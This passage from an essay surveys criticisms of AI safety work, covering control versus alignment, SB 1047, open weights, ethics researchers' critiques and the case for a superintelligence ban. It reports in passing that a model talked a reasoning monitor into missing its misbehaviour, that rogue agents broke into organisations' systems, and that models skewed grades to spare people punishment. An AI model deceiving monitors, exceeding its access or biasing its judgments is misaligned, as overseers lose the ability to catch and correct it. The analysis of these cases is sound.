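They put more hope in control (limiting and monitoring what agents can do) than in alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that control won't be enough without alignment. Anthropic's tests partly support both sides. Its new monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior seen in its incidents. But another monitor, which read the models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. A badly aligned model can therefore weaken some of the controls on it.

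The two camps also draw different lessons from the timing. Kapoor and Narayanan are encouraged that rogue agents were discovered while still clumsy and far from causing serious harm. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators at OpenAI, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that this might be the last warning of its kind. Both could be right about July, but the more important question is whether the next generation of agents will be as easy to catch.

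### Do safety rules protect large companies?

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and Coursera, has argued for years that some large technology companies spread fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, as he told the *Australian Financial Review* in 2023. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would suit Anthropic and burden its rivals. After Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the argument turned to whether product liability could be used instead of a slowdown. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed this idea as part of Sacks's response.

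A safety law can give a large AI company an advantage even if the company never asked for the law and its safety researchers sincerely want it. Suppose the law requires tests and an audit that cost $3 million. A company with revenue of $30 billion would spend 0.01% of it on complying, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend 30%.

Lawmakers can avoid most of this by exempting small developers. Critics answer that a regulator could later lower the threshold for exemption, or that a start-up might grow past it. The larger companies also haven't acted as if they expect to benefit from regulation. According to The Indian Express, they have mostly lobbied against it, with Anthropic one of the few exceptions. Supporters and critics of regulation have argued over a bill in California.

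### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its final version applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any model then on the market was known to have used. Their developers would have had to:

- write and follow a safety plan, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they were following it;
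- be able to shut down every copy of the model under their control;
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage;
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

The bill also protected employees who reported dangers, and the attorney general could sue developers who broke the rules.

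Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, supported the bill. They called it a bare minimum and thought that companies that warned of catastrophe should at least have to test for it. LeCun, Ng and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Ng argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology. He wrote that an electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and its manufacturer can't prevent the second use. Li feared that developers would stop sharing models if they could be held responsible for what others did with them, and that universities would suffer most.

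Ng's comparison to a motor works less well for an agent that can choose its own targets, because a motor does only what the machine around it makes it do. Li's concern was more practical, and amendments partly addressed it. The shutdown duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control, and anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model became responsible for the new version. The original developer still had to take reasonable care over what others might do with the weights, so a company planning to release a very large model had some reason to hesitate.

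OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The bill covered only the largest models, which protected start-ups. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, complaining that this limit left out smaller models that might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored how people would use the models.

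A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it does not require developers to hire auditors or hold back a dangerous model. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would take much the same approach nationally and add an emergency power to shut systems down, as Mowshowitz explains in *AI #179 Part 2*. He was reluctant to support its first version because it would have permanently overridden state laws. According to the newsletter Transformer, a revised version left stronger state laws in place by December 2026.

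Ng and Sacks were right that safety rules can favor large companies, but the thresholds in SB 1047 make it a poor example. A start-up that could spend $100 million training one model could afford an auditor, and computing costs would have kept out far more competitors than compliance costs.

### Open-weight models

The case for open weights is strongest in science. Researchers need to look inside a model to learn why it makes a mistake, and they need the same model a colleague used to check that colleague's result. A company that offers its model only through a website can change or withdraw it at any time. Open weights also help smaller buyers. A hospital can run a model on its own computers, keep its patients' records private, and switch suppliers if the price goes up. LeCun, Ng and Li have defended open models on similar grounds.

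In reply to a 2026 open letter supporting open weights, Mowshowitz argued that open frontier models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this. He points out that a law cannot both let anyone publish any model and prevent the catastrophes that some models might cause. This seems logically right, but it doesn't show which models are dangerous enough to restrict. In a 2024 paper on open models, Kapoor, Narayanan and others proposed asking how much more harm a release would let people do than they already could with existing models and a search engine. For most models, the answer is probably very little.

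The Hugging Face incident makes that question more urgent. OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities of its rogue agents soon. OpenAI could stop its own agents once it noticed them, but nobody could stop copies of an open model running on thousands of private computers. But restrictions in one country would have a limited effect, because developers elsewhere could release an equally capable model. Hugging Face would need better defenses with or without such restrictions, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for resilience implies.

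Safety researchers disagree about whether companies should release open-weight models. Many study these models and could not do their work without them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another of the three investigators at OpenAI, has worried a great deal about AI takeover. Yet he argued in 2025 that releasing open models might be worthwhile even if they helped some people make biological weapons, because openness helps outsiders study AI and shows the public what it can do. Mowshowitz also fears AI takeover but concludes that releasing open models is not worth the risk.

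### The cost of delay

The investor Marc Andreessen made the harshest version of the fourth charge in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths and compared those preventable deaths to murder. If a delay pushes AI's discovery of a cure for a cancer from 2030 to 2031, for example, patients who could have lived will die during that year. They are easy to overlook because nobody will know who they were.

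Safety advocates can accept this and still favor a delay. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, which is far too generous an assumption, a year's delay would lead to 60 million deaths, or 0.75% of everyone alive. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only one death in ten, a reduction of more than 0.075 points would be enough.

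So the fourth charge depends heavily on the first. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% would favor a year's delay, even on the generous assumption, if it removed about a thirteenth of that risk. LeCun thinks there is almost no risk to remove, so for him any delay wastes lives. The calculation also assumes that people would use the extra year to make AI safer. If careful companies waited while reckless ones caught up, the delay could lead to deaths and also increase the risk of extinction.

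Most safety measures delay research much less than a general pause would. A rule about testing hacking agents need not affect a program that looks for new antibiotics, and SB 53 does not require any company to postpone a release. Properly isolating OpenAI's test agents might have slowed one set of experiments, but it would have spared the company from having to investigate the attack and delay its own training runs afterwards.

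## The view that safety research neglects the public and serves the companies

Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng think that safety advocates demand too much of AI developers, but another group of critics, most of them AI ethics researchers, think that the demands are the wrong ones. In their view, the safety agenda suits AI companies much better than it suits the public, especially people whom AI already harms, such as job applicants rejected by biased software.

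The disagreement became widely known in March 2023, when an open letter calling for a six-month pause collected more than 30,000 signatures. Some of the objections came from researchers who also wanted to restrain the industry. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recounts their complaint that the letter focused on speculative risks and ignored harms that AI companies were already causing.

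### The critics' case

The best-known version of the distraction argument is a June 2023 editorial in Nature, which urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The editorial argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, and that this race brings investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It added that such talk lets executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute in New York, which studies the social consequences of AI, told the journal that industry leaders' letters were limiting who counts as an expert.

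Her institute, AI Now, developed the argument in 2025 in *The AGI Mythology*, which argued that promises and warnings about artificial general intelligence (AGI) have much the same effect, because both describe AI as immensely powerful. Its example of a promise comes from Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed the climate harm from data centers because, he said, people are not organized to solve climate change and AI has a better chance. Someone who believes this can justify almost any present harm. The warnings have helped to justify increasingly aggressive American export controls, since a dangerous technology seems like one to keep from China. They have also reduced the policy debate to whether AI development should go faster or slower.

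The institute's case depends partly on AI being much less capable than its makers say. That part is harder to defend after AI agents from several companies broke into real organizations' systems in 2026. But a warning can be true and still help the company that gives it, so the institute's point about who benefits doesn't depend on AI being weak.

Other critics focus on the people giving the warnings. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, criticized effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and time. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, described the movement as overwhelmingly white and male and blamed it for driving AI research and creating a race to spread harmful systems.

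Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how such influence might work. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows online forums about AI risk, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In her spare time she reads papers from the same forums on how to make those models safer. Ahmed and colleagues call the people around her an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The community recruits and persuades through forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. This can narrow the field without anyone planning it. A forecast can inspire a prize, the prize can attract a student, and her paper can serve as evidence for the next forecast.

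*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in the newsletter Transformer, makes a milder version of this complaint. It says that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community outside the universities, which freed them from academia's drawbacks but may also have deprived them of some of its strengths.

### Who pays for safety research

Ahmed and colleagues note that Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, committed large sums to these communities in 2022 through the FTX Future Fund, which closed when FTX went bankrupt later that year. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has been a larger and steadier source. It had directed $336 million to AI safety research, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of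 the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Some safety donors have also invested in AI companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and FTX bought a stake in it.

Coefficient Giving itself sees a problem with relying on one funder. It tells other donors that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, such as Good Ventures. Such a grantee can accept another dollar from Good Ventures only after raising about a dollar elsewhere.

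This means that a few grant officers' opinions about which risks matter can shape a whole field, though it doesn't prove that donors dictate results. Governments have also begun to pay for safety research, but AlgorithmWatch complains that they often fund work on the same question. Its example is Britain's Alignment Project, which studies how to make AI systems follow human goals and also takes money from industry and venture capital.

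### Gebru and Torres on AGI and eugenics

In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published the most sweeping version of the critique. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, traces the wish to build AGI to twentieth-century eugenics. Gebru and Torres use "TESCREAL" as an acronym for seven overlapping belief systems, including transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves; effective altruism; and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. They argue that people who promise an AI utopia and people who fear an AI apocalypse share these beliefs.

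Gebru and Torres also argue that a general-purpose chatbot can't be tested completely, because nobody can list everything people might ask it to do. By contrast, engineers can test a program that reads chest X-rays on thousands of X-rays with known diagnoses. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, quotes their conclusion that developers should build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. Gebru and Torres also say that calling AGI a safety problem lets companies describe themselves as safety organizations while they sell unsafe products and gain power.

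Many safety researchers reject the history as unfair, and some outsiders agree that it runs separate ideas together, as Bristow and colleagues report. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether a label for such loosely connected beliefs explains anything. An idea's origins can be a reason to examine it closely, but they can't show that it is false. The engineering argument is much better, and safety researchers have supplied some of the evidence for it. Anthropic, for example, found that it often could not tell whether its own models had become dangerous. Safety researchers usually conclude that developers need better tests or more time, while Gebru and Torres conclude that developers should build something else.

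The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson made a more moderate case in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*. They pointed out that large companies were investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from their existing products. Without dismissing the dangers of advanced AI, they argued that technical methods alone could not address them, and that technologists should not decide by themselves which harms count or whose values an AI system should follow.

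### Testing the distraction argument

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

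One group of participants read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a catastrophic threat, another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much impact they would have.

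People who had read about catastrophe mostly did not rate immediate harms lower than the control group did, although the distraction argument predicts that they would. In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm by 0.18. In the third experiment, they raised the existential harm ratings by a similar amount (0.25), but the increase in the immediate harm ratings was smaller (0.12) and could have been due to chance. Participants in that experiment thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

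One result did suggest that reading about catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi were testing dozens of hypotheses, which will produce a few apparent effects by chance. After they corrected for this, the result just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The third experiment repeated the comparison with more people and found a difference of 0.11 in the other direction, too small to distinguish from zero.

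The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which a frightening headline displaces other worries. They can't show the effect of years of such headlines. Participants also rated each kind of harm separately, so they could rate both highly. Hoes worded the claim carefully in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

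Warnings of extinction may not hold enough of the public's attention to distract it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting public engagement, and that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, struggle to imagine exponential growth, and can't see themselves in a story about the end of humanity. These findings support the ethics researchers' priorities but weaken their claim that talk of extinction has captured the public's attention.

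People can worry about extinction and biased hiring software at the same time, but a foundation that spends $8 million of its $10 million on deceptive AI has only $2 million left for everything else. Officials' time and companies' hiring budgets are limited in the same way.

Whether safety research has taken money from ethics research depends on what each funder would otherwise have done. Coefficient Giving also pays for global health and protection against pandemics. If it had never become interested in AI, its $336 million might have bought malaria nets, leaving ethics researchers no better off. Competition is more direct inside a company or government institute that has one budget for responsible AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left the influence of funding out of their March 2026 study of the two fields and listed it as an open question.

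### What company researchers study

Ethics researchers also say that company safety work avoids questions about the company's own business. Strauss and colleagues provide the best evidence. They searched the titles and abstracts of generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 for words connected with high-risk uses and harms. They credited each institution according to its share of a paper's authors, for a total of 1,527 papers from five companies and 3,578 from six American universities. About 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers mentioned any of these subjects.

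| Subject | Company papers | Share of company total | University papers | Share of university total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Factual and coding errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Audits and disclosure | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |
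| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

The pattern partly fits the critics' account. Relative to their output, companies published twice as much as universities on factual and coding errors, which annoy paying customers, and about a third as much on misinformation, which mostly harms other people. But companies and universities gave about the same small share of their papers to persuasion, audits and copyright, the subjects closest to how AI companies make money. University researchers don't sell chatbots, so commercial pressure can't fully explain why these subjects get so little attention.

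Limited access to data may also help explain the gap in research. Companies can see how people use their products, but outsiders mostly can't. A psychologist who wants to know whether a chatbot makes lonely teenagers dependent on it would need several months of their conversations, which only the company has. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them, although Character.AI was already facing lawsuits over bots that allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers.

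They also object that companies' reports of harm deal almost entirely with malicious use, such as fraud or malware, and leave out profitable uses that may do as much damage. For example, a company might report that a criminal used its model to win a lonely person's trust and then take their savings, but never study whether its own companion app keeps lonely people paying by similar means.

These counts are rough because a keyword search for "addictive" and "persuasion" would miss a paper about "companionship", and companies may study harms without publishing the results. Strauss and colleagues suspect that Google DeepMind has been withholding research for competitive reasons. Unpublished work can still protect a company's customers, but outsiders cannot check it or learn from it.

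They propose giving outsiders access to companies' records of how people use AI. University researchers would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. In return, companies would get some legal protection. Similar laws already require banks to report suspicious transactions and protect them from being sued for reporting in good faith.

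Strauss and colleagues also trace research on alignment and testing back to writers on existential risk such as Nick Bostrom. Their evidence supports this claim less well, because it shows what researchers studied but not why. A company that wants its chatbot to follow instructions has a good commercial reason to study alignment, even if those writers never influenced it.

### How often safety and ethics researchers work together

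Safety researchers who never work with people who study present harms are more likely to overlook those harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the two groups are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". Many of the matching papers were mainly about something else, so they used a language model to remove those, which left 6,442 papers. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and one agreed with 109 of them and the other with 113.

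Roytburg and Miller called a paper "pure" safety if it contained only safety terms, "pure" ethics if it contained only ethics terms, and "mixed" if it contained both. They labelled each author the same way, based on all their papers. They then drew a network linking people who had written a paper together.

A tiny network shows how the measure works. Ana, Ben and Cara study safety, and Dev, Eve and Finn study ethics. They have these links:

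- Ana–Ben, Ana–Cara and Ben–Cara, all from safety papers
- Dev–Eve and Eve–Finn, both from ethics papers
- Cara–Dev, from an ethics paper

Five of the six links, or 83%, join people in the same camp. Network researchers call this share homophily. Roytburg and Miller found a homophily of 83.1% among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. If authors in two camps of similar size chose their co-authors at random, the share would be about 50%.

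Cara and Dev are also the only bridge between the two camps, which would have no connection if they had never worked together. The shortest path from Ben to Finn runs through both of them. Roytburg and Miller report that connections between the camps in the real network also depend on a small number of people. In their abstract, they write that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging connections, but in their detailed results the figure is 88.1% for the best-connected 5% of authors.

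This concentration is weaker evidence of the divide than it seems, because in any network where a few people have very many co-authors, most paths run through them. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% of authors still carried 86.4% of the connections, so the real division added less than two percentage points.

Their figures for distance are also mixed. Five steps or fewer connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random, which suggests a barrier. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are that close, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher.

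The biggest difficulty is that 51% of the authors in the network count as mixed. Cara is one, because she has written safety papers with Ana and Ben and an ethics paper with Dev. Without her, every link is within a camp and homophily rises to 100%. The same would happen in the real network if it included only pure authors, because a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together. Any joint paper would count towards both authors' labels. To get 83.1%, Roytburg and Miller must have assigned some mixed authors to a camp, so "the same camp" includes people who have worked on both subjects. Joint papers also make co-authors' labels more similar, which raises homophily further.

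The two groups mostly work apart, but Roytburg and Miller's word "schism" is too strong, because half of the regular authors have used the vocabulary of both fields. The study also compares safety researchers only with ethics researchers, so it can't show whether safety researchers have moved away from mainstream machine learning. It set aside about 94% of the papers it started with, and an engineer who had written one safety paper and ten on faster training would not appear in the author network.

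Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf edited the journal issue that carried the papers by Ahmed and colleagues and by Gebru and Torres. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* reports their argument that a few industrialists' wealth and ideology limit what researchers can publish in mainstream computer science venues. Roytburg and Miller found 2,959 pure ethics papers and 2,874 pure safety papers, so conferences are clearly publishing ethics research. But many of the ethics papers appeared at specialist ethics conferences, and a count of topics can't show whether researchers felt free to criticize the companies that employ or fund them.

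### How safety researchers reply

The 2024 article *Big bang, low bar* answers the *Nature* editorial with a principle from risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. The editors would therefore have had to show that extinction was extremely unlikely, not just call it hypothetical. This is a good reason to keep studying the risk, but it doesn't determine how to divide money between a disaster that may never happen and harms that are certain.

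Another reply is that the two concerns usually support each other. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites Hoes and Gilardi's results and advises readers to assume that claims of distraction are false, while acknowledging exceptions. Shared policy goals give this reply some support. Bristow and colleagues note that both groups think technology companies usually fail to take their responsibilities seriously, and that both support many of the same rules. For example, a law that protects whistleblowers can help both an employee who finds racial bias in a product and one who finds that a model can help make weapons.

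Safety advocates can also point to SB 1047, the California bill that Hinton and Bengio supported and that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. People who only wanted to serve the companies would not have backed it. But this support is better evidence of researchers' motives than of their work's effects. A sincere researcher's work can still give a company a better product or a way to reassure regulators, which critics call safetywashing.

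According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics researchers say that safety researchers have dismissed bias and discrimination as "pet issues", and that raising them has hurt some people's careers. Safety researchers say that their critics call them alarmists or compare them to a religion instead of answering their arguments. Some safety researchers compare working only on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

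This dispute stems from disagreements about how likely AI is to escape human control and whom to help first. Suppose a grant could either slightly lower the risk of a disaster that would affect everyone or stop a welfare agency's software from wrongly cutting off benefits to 10,000 poor families. Two researchers who agree on every fact about AI could still disagree about which to fund. One who wants to do the most good for the most people, including future generations, may choose to lower the risk of disaster, while one who gives priority to people who are already badly off may choose to fix the software.

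### Problems that the two fields share

Researchers who don't write papers together may still work on the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for shared problems in 3,550 papers. They took 1,770 from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 from their earlier review of safety research and from the publications of safety laboratories and individual researchers. Either Gyevnár or Kasirzadeh read each paper's title and abstract and assigned it up to three kinds of risk and up to three kinds of remedy.

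AI safety and AI ethics researchers both study models that nobody can explain, benchmarks that exaggerate what models can do, missing information about training data, weak governance, malicious use, and systems that fail when conditions change. But they often want different things from the same research. Suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses a loan. An ethics researcher may want an explanation that the applicant can use to appeal, while a safety researcher may want to look inside the model and correct the fault before it affects anyone else. The same study of the model could help with both, and the bank's customers would benefit from each.

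The language of the two fields is also becoming more similar, mainly because safety papers are starting to read more like ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that some of this similarity may come from researchers writing with AI tools, which makes all scientific prose sound alike.

Some of the differences they found support the critics. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system will affect in its design, for example by asking patients what a medical tool should do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found almost none of this in safety research, and little work on reducing bias. Ethics researchers, for their part, were not studying how to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, although a system that decides on welfare or hiring could hide its reasons as easily as one that writes code.

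Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the two fields start with the problems they share. They suggest joint efforts to find faults in AI systems and workshops where researchers debate their differences. They deliberately left out conflicts in which one side can gain only at the other's expense. They accept that open confrontation may sometimes work better, particularly when a compromise would let a company pass off weak measures as ethical or safe.

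## The view that safety researchers should oppose AI development

In 2022 Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, to imagine oil companies and environmentalists as members of one "broader fossil fuel community". Exxon would do "fossil fuel capabilities" and Greenpeace "fossil fuel safety". They would all go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. Alexander thought AI safety already worked like this. Two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies trying to make AI more capable.

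Employing safety researchers at AI companies makes sense to someone who thinks AI safety is like preventing plane crashes, since aircraft makers employ people to do that. But many safety researchers believed that misaligned AI could end the world, that nobody yet knew how to align it, and that the best hope was to delay superintelligence until somebody did. Helping a company build it seems to conflict with that plan. Alexander said that readers of his posts on AI safety asked him about this more than anything else.

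Alexander defended cooperation anyway. AI companies paid for good safety research and gave their safety teams access to the latest models, and a movement that attacked the companies might lose that funding and access. It might also lose the goodwill of AI researchers, most of whom were neutral or friendly towards safety. He feared they would come to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

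He also worried that a campaign to shame AI companies would mostly hurt those capable of feeling shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, less careful developers would take the lead. He asked whether readers would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. The dates were invented, and he admitted that a longer delay could change the answer, since thirty extra years might give alignment research time to succeed even if a careless company finished first.

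Later that year, Katja Grace argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people who fear a machine that could destroy humanity should at least consider stopping anyone from building it, rather than only trying to build a safer one first.

### Doubts among safety researchers

Some of the researchers who had cooperated with the companies soon had doubts. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 safety experts, conducted for the non-profit FAR.AI between March 2023 and February 2024. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed. Three complained that the safety community was too cozy with the companies. Safety researchers who work for a company may want it to beat its competitors, and their contracts limit what they can say about it, in some cases for life.

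Daniel Filan, one of the 17, also made a comparison with oil. If people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, he said, "you might think that something was going wrong". But he didn't conclude that everyone should leave. He contrasted an inside game, in which researchers join companies and try to make them more careful, with an outside game of public pressure, which is what environmentalists mostly play. He found it hard to tell which works better. Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because ChatGPT had got policymakers interested in AI.

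Despite their doubts about the companies, few of these researchers campaigned for a pause. Three said that calling for one was a mistake, and a fourth supported it. Nora Belrose argued that a pause would force alignment researchers to test their ideas on weak models, could lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended, and would drive some research underground.

McLean did not raise every topic in every interview, so "five of 17" means at least five held the view. He also sought out people with varied opinions, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was available. That is a serious gap because MIRI makes the strongest case against building superintelligence at all.

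### Yudkowsky and Soares's case for stopping

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, sets out their reasoning, which has roughly these steps:

1. If AI companies carry on, one of them will eventually build a superintelligence.
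2. Developers "grow" an AI through training and don't write its behavior line by line, so they can't read its goals in its billions of parameters.
3. Training an AI to succeed at hard tasks makes it pursue goals, and these will differ from the goals its developers had in mind.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would defeat humanity.
5. Developers can't learn to prevent this by trial and error, because methods that work on weaker AI may fail on the first AI that is able to kill everyone.

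Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which favored people who survived and had children but produced people who crave ice cream. Training an AI to be helpful could go wrong in the same way. If they are right, no company could build superintelligence safely. A company's intentions would hardly matter, because careful and careless developers alike would lose control.

Critics reject different steps of this argument. Yann LeCun denies that today's language models lead to superintelligence. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* denies that a capable AI must come to want anything, though its author has since pointed to contrary evidence from Anthropic. In that work, models told that a bad grade would get a transcript's author "punished" gave good grades about 74% of the time. When good grades led to punishment instead, the figure fell to 3%. The models seem to have had a preference that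 interfered with their grading, though that is far from wanting to take over the world.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of building their conclusion into their definition of intelligence. They do define superintelligence partly by its ability to strategize and plot. But a machine could have the ability to plot without wanting to, so they still need a separate argument about goals, which their comparison with evolution is meant to supply. Kraus doubts that comparison because no engineer could pause evolution, test the results and make changes. He also questions whether a misaligned AI would win, since other AI models could monitor it and laboratories could make it harder for anyone to start a pandemic.

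The most important disagreement for safety researchers is about trial and error. In a 2025 review, also on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander put the risk of catastrophe below 25% and said he didn't understand why Yudkowsky and Soares expected one AI to become dangerous too quickly for anyone to notice. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a reply from another safety researcher, similarly argues that the years before superintelligence will offer many chances to reduce the risk, and that most safety work should try to use them.

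The rogue agents of 2026 fit this gradual picture, since people caught them while they were still clumsy. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that, but they compare relying on tests of weaker AI to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. Experiments on weaker AI can't fully settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about whether the results will apply to stronger AI.

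### When a careful company should compete

These estimates of risk largely determine whether a safety researcher should help a careful company. Suppose such a company has an even chance of reaching superintelligence before a reckless rival. If the careful company stays out of the race, the rival will build superintelligence alone. The percentages below are invented chances of catastrophe.

| Assumption | Careful company finishes first | Rival finishes first | Overall risk if the careful company competes | Risk if it stays out |
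|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care halves the risk | 20% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| Care helps, but competing makes both hurry | 35% | 55% | 45% | 40% |
| Care hardly helps | 97% | 99% | 98% | 99% |

Alexander's argument for cooperation assumes something like the top row. In the middle row, competition leaves both companies less time for safety and adds 15 points to each risk, so the careful company does more harm than good. If competition added only 10 points, the harm and good would be equal. The bottom row is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's view. Competing still lowers the risk by one point there, but the risk is very high either way.

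A treaty that stopped everyone could do better than any of these options, so people who agree about the danger may still disagree because only some of them think a treaty is possible. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review, says that mainstream safety organizations see the book's position as giving up valuable work for policies that nobody could implement and would wreck the world economy.

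### What a ban would involve

MIRI's *Summary* describes a draft treaty from November 2025 that would begin with the United States and China and prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations. GPT-4, released in 2023, used more than 10²⁵, and the threshold in California's SB 1047 was a hundred times the treaty's limit. Countries would also have to move any cluster of more than 16 H100s, a common AI chip, or their equivalent into monitored facilities. A cluster of about that size cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own one. If a country or group tried to build superintelligence anyway, signatories could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack its facilities.

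The treaty would permit narrow uses such as medical diagnosis, but it would stop most of what AI companies now do. Alexander thinks major powers could enforce such a ban if they agreed to it, as they have enforced other arms control treaties, but he is more interested in how to get them to agree. MIRI suggests starting with smaller steps, such as promises not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and expects that a crisis or a change in public opinion could make a ban possible. In September 2026, according to *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

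Some campaigners think insiders make agreement harder by asking for too little. Connor Leahy, now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, made this complaint with his co-author Gabe. They describe people who would like AI progress to stop but think that is infeasible, and so publicly support only milder measures to protect their credibility. If enough experts do this, politicians will reasonably conclude that few experts want AI progress to stop.

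### Jacob Coxon's resignation

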